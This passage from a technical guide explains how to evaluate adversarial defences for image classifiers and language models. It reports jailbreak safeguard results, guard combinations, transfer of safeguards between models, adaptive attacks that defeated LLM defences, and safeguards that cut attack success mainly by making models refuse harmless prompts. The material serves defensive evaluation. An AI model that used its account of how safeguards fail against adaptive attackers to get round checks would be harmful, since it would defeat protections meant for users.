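| Filter for suspicious phrases | 35% | 25% |
| Standing reminder to refuse harmful requests | 10% | 5% |
| Rewording the prompt before the model answers it | 60% | 5% |
| Filter for unusual characters and encodings | 50% | 45% |

Rewording the prompt seemed to protect Llama almost completely and to make Mistral slightly more vulnerable. The increase on Mistral, from 10 successful prompts to 12, could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the effect differs between the models. Rewording lowered the success rate by 40 points on Llama and raised it by 10 on Mistral, a difference of 50 points. If the four results are treated as separate samples, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 11 to 89 points.

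That interval assumes the judge scored answers correctly, but the judge had a known fault. It searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. In the main experiment, which used 250 prompts per model, this fault accounted for at least 49 of the 102 successes recorded against Llama. A judge that assessed the content of the answers put the attack success rate on Llama at 18.4% instead of 40.8%. Niloy and Rahaman scored the safeguards only with the faulty judge and call those results provisional.

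The safeguard also differed between the two models, because each model reworded its own prompts. The experiment therefore repeated a procedure, much like a training recipe, and Mistral may have been worse at rewording. Using one model to reword the prompts for both would have separated differences in rewording ability from differences in how the models respond to reworded prompts.

The standing reminder did well on both models, but the researchers didn't measure how often it made the models refuse harmless requests. This matters because a safeguard that made a model refuse everything would also have an attack success rate of zero.

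### Choosing safeguards on old models and testing them on new ones

A better way to test transfer is to choose the safeguards on some models and then try them on others. Luo and Han (2026) did this with combinations of safeguards in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. Some of the safeguards were separate models, called guards, that block harmful prompts or answers, and others added text to the prompt.

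The researchers started with 19 attacks and 15 safeguards. They chose five attacks that worked well on undefended models and dropped the safeguards that made answers to normal questions much worse. They then measured how much the remaining safeguards reduced the five attacks' success on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. An attack counted as successful on a harmful request if any of its permitted attempts worked, the same worst-case reasoning used in robust accuracy.

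Luo and Han tested their three recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and gemini-3.1-flash-lite. They used a new set of 200 harmful requests, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the old set. The figures are average percentage reductions in the attack success rate, so a 90% reduction would lower a rate of 50% to 5%.

| Combination | Older models | GPT-5.4-mini | gemini-3.1-flash-lite |
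|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on prompts and answers, plus a reminder | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Guards on prompts and answers | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Two guards on prompts only | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

The reductions on the newer models are about as large as on the older ones, which is good evidence that the combinations still work on other models against the same attacks. Luo and Han didn't test any other combinations on the newer models, so these three may no longer be the best choice for them.

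The test was also fairly easy for the prompt guards. A prompt guard reads the prompt before the model does, so it blocks the same prompts whichever model it protects. The two prompt guards wrongly blocked 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts on both newer models. The two larger combinations rejected between 7.2% and 8.0%, while the models without safeguards rejected none.

An attacker who knows about the safeguards would try to write prompts that get past them. Luo and Han chose their attacks on undefended models and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular safeguards. The large reductions therefore apply to the five attacks tested and may overstate the protection against an attacker who adapts. The two newer models are also small and less advanced than the leading models. In trial runs on the most advanced commercial models, the attacks almost never succeeded even without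 added safeguards, so there was no meaningful reduction to measure.

### Predicting where a safeguard will work

Testing every safeguard on every model takes a lot of time and money. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried to predict the results from how similarly models behave. They gave 82 models from 24 providers the same prompts and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $v_{ij}$ is the average list for model $i$ on prompt $j$, the distance between models $i$ and $k$ over $m$ prompts is

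$$D_{ik}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|v_{ij}-v_{kj}\|^2}$$

Two models are close if they give similar answers to most of the prompts.

The researchers used the models' positions, together with a few direct attacks on each new model, to identify the quarter of models easiest to jailbreak. With 50 prompts per model instead of the full 2,622, their method scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.25. The similarities between models helped most with only about five prompts. With many prompts, counting successful attacks alone worked about as well.

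Helm and colleagues tested separately whether a particular safeguard helps a model, because the model's susceptibility without a safeguard doesn't show this. Their safeguard places one example of an attack and a refusal before the user's prompt. For each of 23 development models, they tried 220 such examples and kept the one that worked best. They then used the chosen examples on other models.

The safeguards worked less well the further apart the two models were. The correlation between distance and benefit was −0.88 with a judge that looks for refusal phrases and −0.82 with a language model as judge. Both correlations use the averages of ten groups, which hide much of the variation between individual pairs of models. Distance therefore predicts the benefit of a single transfer less well than it predicts a group's average.

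For 30 models, the researchers could compare an example from the development model that behaved most similarly with one from a model by the same provider. The first lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 points and the second by 28.6. With the language model as judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Choosing by similar behaviour therefore worked slightly better than choosing by provider, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the judge, and either choice achieved most of the reduction.

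Much of that reduction may come from a general tendency to refuse. With their own best examples in place, the development models answered 41% of 100 harmless prompts, down from 73%. By the language-model judge's scoring, the rate fell from 68% to 47%. In a check on 11 models with new attacks, successful attacks dropped by about as much as answers to harmless prompts. A safeguard can therefore appear to transfer well because it makes every model refuse more, so an evaluator has to measure refusals of harmless prompts on each new model as well as successful attacks.

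Helm and colleagues also repeated the study on a single model, gemma-3-4b-it, with 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Without the safeguard, the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, depending on the system prompt. A developer who tests a safeguard with one system prompt and deploys it on the same model with another has therefore changed something that can greatly affect how often attacks succeed.

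## Attacking every defended classifier with equal care

Suppose the team with two filters puts filter A in front of two classifiers and attacks both systems using PGD with identical settings. After 100 steps, robust accuracy is 41% on classifier 1 and 52% on classifier 2, so the filter seems to protect classifier 2 better. The team then runs longer attacks, and the difference disappears. These figures are invented:

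| Attack steps | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 60% |
| 100 | 41% | 52% |
| 200 | 40% | 44% |
| 400 | 40% | 40% |
| 800 | 40% | 40% |

The settings were the same, but the 100-step attack was weaker against classifier 2. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, and the gap can be wider for one classifier than for another. Let $u_j$ be the share of images on which classifier $j$ has an error within the budget that the attack missed. Then

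$$\hat{R}_j=R_j+u_j,\qquad \hat{R}_2-\hat{R}_1=(R_2-R_1)+(u_2-u_1)$$

A difference in $u$ looks exactly like a difference in robustness. It can make a filter that protects two classifiers equally seem to transfer badly, or hide a real failure on one of them. A small p-value can't correct for this difference.

### How one attack can be strong and weak

Two networks can make exactly the same decisions and still get different robustness figures from the same attack. Croce and Hein (2020) explain how in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which score is highest, so the network's decisions and its true robustness stay the same.

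PGD, however, usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on probabilities computed from the scores. With $z_i$ for the score of class $i$, $p_i$ for its probability and $y$ for the correct class, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If there are two classes and the correct one's score leads by 2, the wrong class has a probability of about 12%. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises the lead to 200 and lowers that probability to about $10^{-87}$. Computers usually store a network's numbers in a format that rounds this to zero. The whole gradient then becomes zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

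Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. More steps would not have helped, because the attack would have stayed where it was. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack work much better.

Their remedy is an objective that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It divides the lead of the correct class by the distance between the highest score, $z_{(1)}$, and the third highest, $z_{(3)}$:

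$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the fraction, because its top and bottom increase by the same factor. Croce and Hein compared this objective with the undivided lead on 43 defended models. The undivided lead gave a robust accuracy up to 21 points higher on some models and was never more than 5 points lower. A team that used only the undivided lead could therefore overestimate one classifier's robust accuracy by 21 points and another's not at all.

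### A procedure for each classifier

An attack that suits one defence often has to change for the next. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences. The developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, yet developers had often taken an attack that beat an earlier defence and not adapted it to their own.

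Their advice can be turned into a procedure that the team repeats for each defended classifier:

1. Attack the whole system, including the filter, as one function.
2. Choose an objective that suits this system.
3. Check that the search has converged, using more steps, several step sizes and several random starting points.
4. Add an attack that doesn't use gradients.
5. Count an image as correctly classified only if it withstands every attack.

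The team has to check that a higher value of the chosen objective means a more successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues found evaluations in which even reaching the highest possible value might not have produced an error. Aiming for one particular wrong class sometimes helps. Against a defence that detects altered images, the attacker can instead make the network's internal response to the image resemble its response to an ordinary image of another class.

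Tramèr and colleagues start with the simplest attack and add complications only when it fails, because the cause of a failure is easier to find in a simple attack. When robust accuracy stops falling, the search may have found nearly all it can, as in the invented table, or the gradient may be zero. To judge convergence, the team should therefore look at the gradient and the objective as well as the accuracy.

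Treating classifiers equally means applying the same rules to each, even if the final settings differ. For example, the team might keep doubling the number of attack steps until doubling lowers robust accuracy by less than one point, and try any attack that works on one classifier on all the others. It should fix these rules in advance and apply them to both filters, especially if it invented one of them and so has an interest in the result.

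Taking equal care over 96 defended evaluations is a lot of work. To reduce it, the team can tune each attack on a few hundred images and run only the final version on the full test set.

### Filters and classifiers without useful gradients

Some filters contain a step that has no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. The attacker can run the real step when computing the system's answer but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues note that the approximation can often be very crude for a filter that removes noise. The attacker treats the filter's output as equal to its input, so the classifier's gradient passes back to the image unchanged.

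This doesn't work for a decision tree, which has no useful gradient. If a tree splits on whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5, changing the pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the score. The score stays flat until some pixel crosses a threshold, then jumps.

The evaluator can instead use a search that needs only the classifier's scores or predicted labels. Its changes must be large enough to cross the trees' split thresholds, so settings tuned on neural networks may fail on trees. The evaluator can also train a smooth substitute for the trees and transfer attacks from it.

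An exact solver like the one Kantchelian and colleagues used can sometimes attack trees without a filter, though it makes the comparison with neural networks uneven. If a neural filter stands in front of the trees, the solver would have to handle the filter too, which is usually impractical, so a gradient-free search on the whole system is more realistic.

### Standard collections of attacks

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to make evaluations depend less on the evaluator's tuning. It combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD with different objectives. These two start with large steps, and when progress slows, they halve the step size and return to the best image found so far. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries to the classifier and needs no gradients.

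Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Hand-tuned PGD sometimes did better than their automatic version, mainly on defences that hide the gradient.

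The four attacks are useful together because their strength varies with the defence. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) examined a network whose robust accuracy was 32.3% under the developers' PGD attack, 8.2% under AutoAttack's version of PGD and 0.7% under FAB.

The software matters as well. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise results from AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks. Every attack gets the same number of passes through the network, and AttackBench keeps the best altered image from the whole run rather than the last one. It then measures how close each attack comes to the best result from all the attacks combined, across a range of budgets.

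On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's version of PGD scored 90.9% by this measure in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of objective. A team that uses one library for some classifiers and another for the rest could mistake a difference in software for a difference in robustness.

Scionis and colleagues used a similar measure to check how evenly AutoAttack works across 30 robust models. Their scale compares an attack with a large pool of other attacks, and 100% means it matched the pool's best result at every budget. When the limit was on the Euclidean size of the change to the image, AutoAttack scored between 93.7% and almost 100%. It averaged 98.5% on the 20 CIFAR-10 models and 96.4% on the ten ImageNet models, so a comparison between those datasets would slightly favour the ImageNet models. When the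 limit was on the change to each pixel value, the scores were much more even, from 98.3% to 99.9%.

Most of these models rely on adversarial training and have ordinary gradients, so the unevenness could be much greater for unusual filters.

Scionis and colleagues also built new collections of attacks from their pool. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds computation wherever it gives the largest improvement per unit of computation. They chose the collections using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. For Euclidean distance, the largest collection scored between 98.4% and almost 100% on the 13 held-out models, a much narrower range than AutoAttack's. The comparison somewhat favours the new collections, because scores are measured against the pool those collections came from. Nobody knows how far the whole pool's results are from the true minimum.

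### Planting errors for the attack to find

A more direct way to check an attack is to give it a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann and colleagues modify a defended network so that every test image has an error within the budget, then count how often the attack finds one. For each image, the test works as follows:

1. Create many slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
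2. Keep the filter and every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the original image.

If the new layer separates the copies perfectly, every copy at the limit is a successful attack. Otherwise, the evaluator skips the image. An attack that misses these known errors may also miss errors in the real system.

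Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to published evaluations of 13 defences that stronger attacks could break. To pass, an attack had to succeed on at least 95% of the images, and 11 of the 13 original attacks failed.

One of the attacks found the planted errors only 4% of the time. The developers' code let some of the network's layers adjust during the attack, so the network kept changing. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted error. The defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

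An attack can pass the test and still give misleading results. In one published evaluation, the attack pushed each image away from the class the network had predicted rather than the correct one, so it could correct the network's existing mistakes. The test didn't detect this flaw because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In another case, the planted errors were so easy to find that random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. Evaluators should therefore run a random search alongside the attack, and make the test harder if both do well.

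An attack with a low score can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks broke the defences they targeted but still failed the test, so even stronger attacks may exist.

The basic test needs a network whose last layer is linear, which means it computes each class score as a weighted sum. Other classifiers, including trees, may need their own version of the test. A team comparing several classifiers can run the test on each and report the result beside the robust accuracy. If the attack finds all the planted errors on six classifiers but only half of them on two others, high robust accuracy on those two is weak evidence of protection.

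### Repeated attempts against randomised defences

Some filters add random noise, so the system can classify the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time. An attacker who can retry needs only one wrong answer. If the system classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it withstands $N$ attempts with probability $p^N$.

Two classifiers with equal robust accuracy after one attempt can therefore differ greatly after five. Suppose, behind a noisy filter, classifier 1 is always right on 80% of the attacked images and always wrong on the rest, while classifier 2 has an 80% chance of being right on each attempt at each image. Both have 80% robust accuracy after one attempt. After five, classifier 1 still has 80%, but classifier 2 has $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

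Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect for randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They compared the usual version, which draws new noise for every answer, with one that always uses the same noise. Under repeated attack attempts, the usual version was less robust, even when each answer was a majority vote over 100 noisy copies.

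Randomness can also make an attack look weaker than it needs to be. The gradient depends on the noise, so a direction that works with one draw may not work with the next. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over several draws. Writing $L_r$ for the attack's objective when the noise is $r$, the attacker follows

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

The number of draws, $n$, is another setting to check on each classifier. If $n$ is too small for one of them, the attack on that classifier will be weaker.

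Lucas and colleagues also fixed the noise in DiffPure and attacked it with AutoAttack's version of PGD. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when the filter alternated between two. Three patterns gave the same accuracy as fresh noise. They conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise, not from its randomness. Some of the 21-point difference between fresh and fixed noise may arise because changing noise disrupts the attack's search. Better attacks have also found much lower robust accuracy for DiffPure than 88%.

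For a randomised filter, the team should report the number of attempts as well as the budget, and allow the same number of attempts on every classifier. The team can also attack a version with fixed noise to check whether the attack works when the filter stays the same between steps.

### Transfer attacks in a source-by-target table

After attacking each classifier directly, the team can try the altered images on all the others. It records the results in a table, with a row for each classifier under attack and a column for each classifier used to make the images. If an image made for another classifier fools the target where the direct attack failed, the team should count it as an error in the target's worst-case result and look for the fault in the direct attack.

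Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) show in *Defense That Attacks* how much the result of a transfer attack can depend on its source. They trained 36 architectures adversarially on ImageNet, then tested transfer from eight sources to 16 targets, where half of each group had ordinary training. The table gives the accuracy of four adversarially trained targets on 2,000 images at a budget of 16/255. The four sources in the columns were also adversarially trained.

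| Target | No attack | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B0 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-Tiny | Average of four ordinary sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 64% | 7% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 46% |
| ResNet-152 | 61% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 23% | 47% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 68% | 12% | 6% | 12% | 28% | 48% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68% | 22% | 17% | 20% | 7% | 53% |

The transformer ViT-B/16 looks like the most robust target when the source is DenseNet-121 and the least robust when the source is ViT-Tiny. Under a direct PGD attack at only 5/255, all four targets had between 8% and 12% accuracy. Most of the differences in the table therefore seem to come from how closely each target resembles the source.

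Across all pairs, adversarially trained targets kept 13% accuracy when the source was also adversarially trained and 48% when it had ordinary training. The attack budget of 16/255 was eight times the training budget, so these figures don't measure how well the targets resist changes of the size they were trained to resist.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used more usual budgets, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They collected 71 defended CIFAR-10 models and 21 defended ImageNet models from RobustBench. After setting some aside as sources and leaving out others that did not work with every attack, they had 66 and 17 defended targets. These are average accuracies over nine transfer attacks, where the defended source is a model of middling robustness:

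| Targets | No attack | Undefended source | Defended source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 94.0% | 22.6% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 87.7% | 85.2% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 75.8% | 42.6% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet, defended | 71.7% | 70.0% | 67.4% |

An evaluator who used only undefended sources would conclude that transfer attacks reduce the accuracy of the defended CIFAR-10 models by 2.5 points. Attacks from the defended source reduced it by 9 points on average, and the most successful one reduced it by 17.

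Both studies found that defended targets are easier to fool with images made on defended sources, but their results differ for undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained sources were still slightly better, leaving undefended targets with 27% accuracy compared with 33% for ordinary sources. Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended sources were far better. The two studies used different attacks and budgets, and Awad and colleagues trained their sources against very small changes. Any of these could explain the difference.

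A team that tests a training recipe should therefore include sources trained with that recipe, and a team that tests a filter should make some of the adversarial images with the filter in place. Both should try several sources, because Fenaux and colleagues tested ten defended CIFAR-10 sources, from the least to the most robust, and found no consistent link between a source's robustness and how well its images fooled other models.

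Language-model defences, like those for image classifiers, are difficult to attack properly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 recent ones.

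## Measuring uncertainty for one classifier

Suppose the team tests both of its filters in front of the same classifier, one of its eight, and attacks them with equal care. On 10,000 test images, robust accuracy is 55.0% with filter A and 54.3% with filter B. Using other test images, repeating the attack, or retraining the filters would each change the result by a different amount, so whether chance could explain the 0.7-point gap depends on which of these the team has in mind.

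| Source of variation | Question it answers | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Which images are in the test set | How would this trained system do on other images of the same kind? | A formula applied to a single evaluation |
| Randomness in the attack or the defence | Would the same evaluation of the same system give the same figure again? | Repeat the attack with other seeds |
| The training seed | What should someone expect who trains the defence again? | Retrain the defence and attack each new version |

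### The choice of test images

If the measured robust accuracy on $n$ images is $\hat R$, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. Near 50% robust accuracy, the margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images and 1.0 point with 10,000. To halve the margin, an evaluator needs four times as many images.

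Adding and subtracting this margin works badly near 0% and 100%. If a system fails on all 100 test images, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. Yet a system with a true robust accuracy of 2% would fail on all 100 about 13% of the time. Wilson's interval avoids the problem. It contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from the true accuracy instead of the measured one. With $z=1.96$, its two ends are

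$$\frac{\hat R+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 0 successes in 100, this gives 0% to 3.7%. Near 50% with 1,000 images, the two methods agree almost exactly.

Many researchers use the *bootstrap* instead. They draw $n$ images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, calculate the accuracy, and do this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. This method has the same weakness when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For example, *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested face recognition systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. One undefended network matched all 156 unaltered pairs from the VGG-Face collection. Every bootstrap sample of those pairs also scores 100%, so the published interval runs from 100.0% to 100.0%. Wilson's interval for the same result runs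 from 97.6% to 100%.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Shapira and colleagues attacked these systems by using an image generator to change a face slightly, for example its apparent age, its pose or the lighting. Their defence, StyleAT, trains the network on such altered faces. Running every attack on one model takes roughly a day on one graphics processor, so they tested only 216 pairs from one collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and 156 from VGG-Face. Here are the results for a ResNet at a medium attack budget, with Wilson intervals calculated from the published percentages:

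| Test set | No defence | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, 216 pairs | 70.8% (64.5 to 76.5) | 84.3% (78.8 to 88.5) |
| VGG-Face, 156 pairs | 59.6% (51.8 to 67.0) | 65.4% (57.6 to 72.4) |

The intervals are 10 to 15 points wide. At the highest budget on VGG-Face, StyleAT led by 0.7 points, which is one pair of photographs.

Shapira and colleagues describe the defence as statistically separated from no defence on LFW, where the intervals don't overlap, and not fully separated on VGG-Face, where they do. The first conclusion is sound for these trained networks and this attack. The second doesn't follow, because two intervals can overlap even when a test would find a clear difference. Suppose two independent results have the same standard error $s$ and their 95% intervals just touch. The results are then $2\times1.96\,s$ apart, and the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt2\,s$, so they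 differ by about 2.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. Requiring the intervals to separate is therefore much stricter than using the usual 0.05 threshold.

Comparing the intervals also ignores that both networks were tested on the same pairs of photographs. On VGG-Face, the undefended network got 93 pairs right and StyleAT got 102. If the two networks were equally good, each pair on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either one. If StyleAT corrected nine of the undefended network's errors and made no new ones, the two-sided p-value is 0.004. If it corrected 39 errors and made 30 new ones, the p-value is about 0.3. The published percentages and intervals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth without the number of disagreements.

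### McNemar's test

McNemar's test turns this reasoning into a formula for any two systems tested on the same inputs. For the two filters, the team sorts the 10,000 images by which system withstood its attacks:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 5,080 | 420 |
| **A wrong** | 350 | 4,150 |

The 5,080 images that both systems got right and the 4,150 that both got wrong don't help to tell the filters apart. The test uses only the other 770. Write $b$ for the number of images on which A alone was right and $c$ for the number on which B alone was right. The statistic is

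$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(420-350)^2}{420+350}=\frac{4900}{770}\approx 6.36$$

If the two systems had equal robust accuracy against these attacks, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 6.36 about 1.2% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.012. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as with the nine pairs.

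An unpaired test treats the two results as if they came from separate sets of images. For 55.0% and 54.3% on 10,000 images each, the standard error of the difference is 0.70 points, and the p-value is about 0.32. The paired standard error is only 0.28 points:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.2 to 1.2 points with pairing and from −0.7 to 2.1 without it. The same images and attacks therefore give fairly strong evidence or almost none, depending on whether the team kept the result for each image. If the team publishes those results rather than only the percentages, later researchers can run paired tests against its defence.

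Each image must be counted only once in McNemar's test. If the team combines the results from its three trained copies of each filter, it has 30,000 results from only 10,000 images. The copies probably fail on many of the same images, so treating their results as independent could make the p-value too small. If the team runs the test on all eight classifiers, it also has to correct for the number of tests.

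### Randomness in the attack and the defence

Most attacks start from a random point, so they may find an error in one run and miss it in the next. This usually matters little for a standard attack on an adversarially trained network. *RobustBench* (2020) ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four defended networks, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs was at most 0.018 percentage points. One of the networks had a robust accuracy of 62.82% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. For this network, the standard error from the choice of 10,000 images is 0.48 points, about 30 times as large.

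The software version affected the results more than the attack's random seed did. For a single ImageNet model, different versions of two standard libraries changed clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of the 5,000 images. The developers suspect that the versions resize images slightly differently, and they kept the versions fixed to avoid this variation.

Other attacks depend more on chance. Square Attack, part of AutoAttack, proposes random changes and keeps those that help. *Square Attack* (2019) reports ten runs on 1,000 images against an adversarially trained MNIST network. The standard deviation across runs was 0.1 points when the limit applied to the change in each pixel and 1.4 points when it applied to the Euclidean size of the whole change. The variation can be larger when the attacker trains a network to produce the changes, because the result then also depends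 on that network's training seed. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022), accuracy under such an attack on a set of aircraft photographs differed by more than four points between runs.

If the defended system is not random, the evaluator should take the worst result for each image across all runs, not the average, just as with several different attacks. A large standard deviation between runs then means that each run is missing errors that another finds, so the evaluator needs more runs.

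Randomness in the defence adds variation of its own. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) measured its effect in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*. Their method, Hedge Defense, moves each incoming image a little before the network classifies it, starting from a random point. They evaluated eight robust CIFAR-10 networks three times each with nine attacks. Without any added change, AutoAttack's results varied between evaluations by no more than 0.02 points. With plain random noise, they varied by up to 0.08, and some other attacks varied by almost 0.3. (Wu and colleagues call these figures variances and don't define them further.)

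Such small variation shows that the measurement is repeatable, but the attack could still be weak. Wu and colleagues computed their main attacks against the network alone, and Hedge Defense raised one network's robust accuracy from 63.17% to 66.38%. When they included the defence in the attack, using an approximate gradient, accuracy fell to 65.78%. This 0.6-point drop is more than seven times the 0.08 points by which the first result varied between evaluations. A better gradient might lower accuracy further, and repeating either attack would not reveal that.

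If the filter is randomised, the team also has to define success before running McNemar's test, for example as classifying an image correctly on all five attempts. Otherwise, some of the 770 disagreements may come from random noise that would change in the next run.

### Training again with another seed

McNemar's test compared one trained copy of filter A with one trained copy of filter B. A claim about the two methods has to hold for other copies too. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of robust accuracy between training seeds, and suppose the team trains each filter $k$ times. The standard error of the difference between the averages is

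$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.3 points and each method is run once, the standard error of the difference is 0.42 points. A's lead of 0.7 points is then 1.65 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. So the team has fairly strong evidence that this copy of A beats this copy of B, but only weak evidence that training by method A gives a better filter. Allowing for other test images would weaken the evidence further.

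The team has in fact trained each filter three times. If the averages still differ by 0.7 points, the lead becomes 2.9 standard errors. The team has to estimate $\sigma$ from those six runs, and a t-test that allows for this requires 2.8 standard errors for a p-value of 0.05, so the lead is just significant at the 0.05 level. Three runs are a poor basis for estimating $\sigma$. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for $\sigma$ after three runs of one method is about 0.5 to 6 times the measured value. After ten runs, it is 0.7 to 1.8 times.

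Looking at individual images makes it easy to underrate seed variation. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) describes an experiment that trained MNIST networks with five seeds and measured the size of the change that fools a network. This size varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed. But averaging over 10,000 images removes most of the variation between images, while reducing the variation between seeds requires more than one training run.

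A few studies of adversarial training have repeated the training and measured how much the results vary. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) gives figures for ten copies of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) covers two recipes with a ResNet-18, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) covers four recipes against an attacker who may change up to 20 pixels. The last column of the table gives the gap between single runs of two recipes that would equal 1.96 standard errors, assuming both recipes vary equally.

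| Study | Runs per recipe | Average robust accuracy | Standard deviation | Lead needed with one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Robustness*, 8/255 | 10 | 54.4% | 0.39 points | 1.1 points |
| *Robustifying Adversarial Training*, 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 | 4 | 43.1% and 39.2% | 0.61 and 0.74 points | 1.7 to 2.1 points |
| *Fast Adversarial Training*, 20 pixels | 3 | 61.2% to 65.5% | 0.2 to 0.7 points | 0.6 to 1.9 points |

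(The first study gives its result as "54.44±0.39%" without defining the second number, which is probably a standard deviation.)

These results suggest that a five-point lead of one adversarially trained network over another is very unlikely to come from the seed, while a half-point lead easily could. Even with repeated runs, a comparison can remain inconclusive. In the study of sparse attacks, two versions of the same fast method averaged 63.0% and 62.1% over three runs each, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6, so the gap is about 1.7 standard errors.

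All three studies retrained whole networks, so their figures may not apply to filters. A filter's developer should also measure what happens when users retrain the classifier, because retraining it lowered the performance of Cann and colleagues' filter by 12 points.

Some safeguards vary much more. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) concerns an attacker who retrains a published model to make it harmful, which is a different threat from evasion. It compares two safeguards, RepNoise and BECON, by a harmfulness score that should be low. After 20 rounds of harmful training, the scores with three seeds were as follows:

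| Safeguard | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

The main comparison used only the first seed, on which RepNoise appeared to be the better safeguard. The order reversed on the other two seeds. The three runs show that RepNoise is unreliable, but they don't establish which safeguard has the lower average. RepNoise's standard deviation is 14.8 points, so the 6.8-point gap is less than one standard error.

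### Ten seeds and a spread of 29 points

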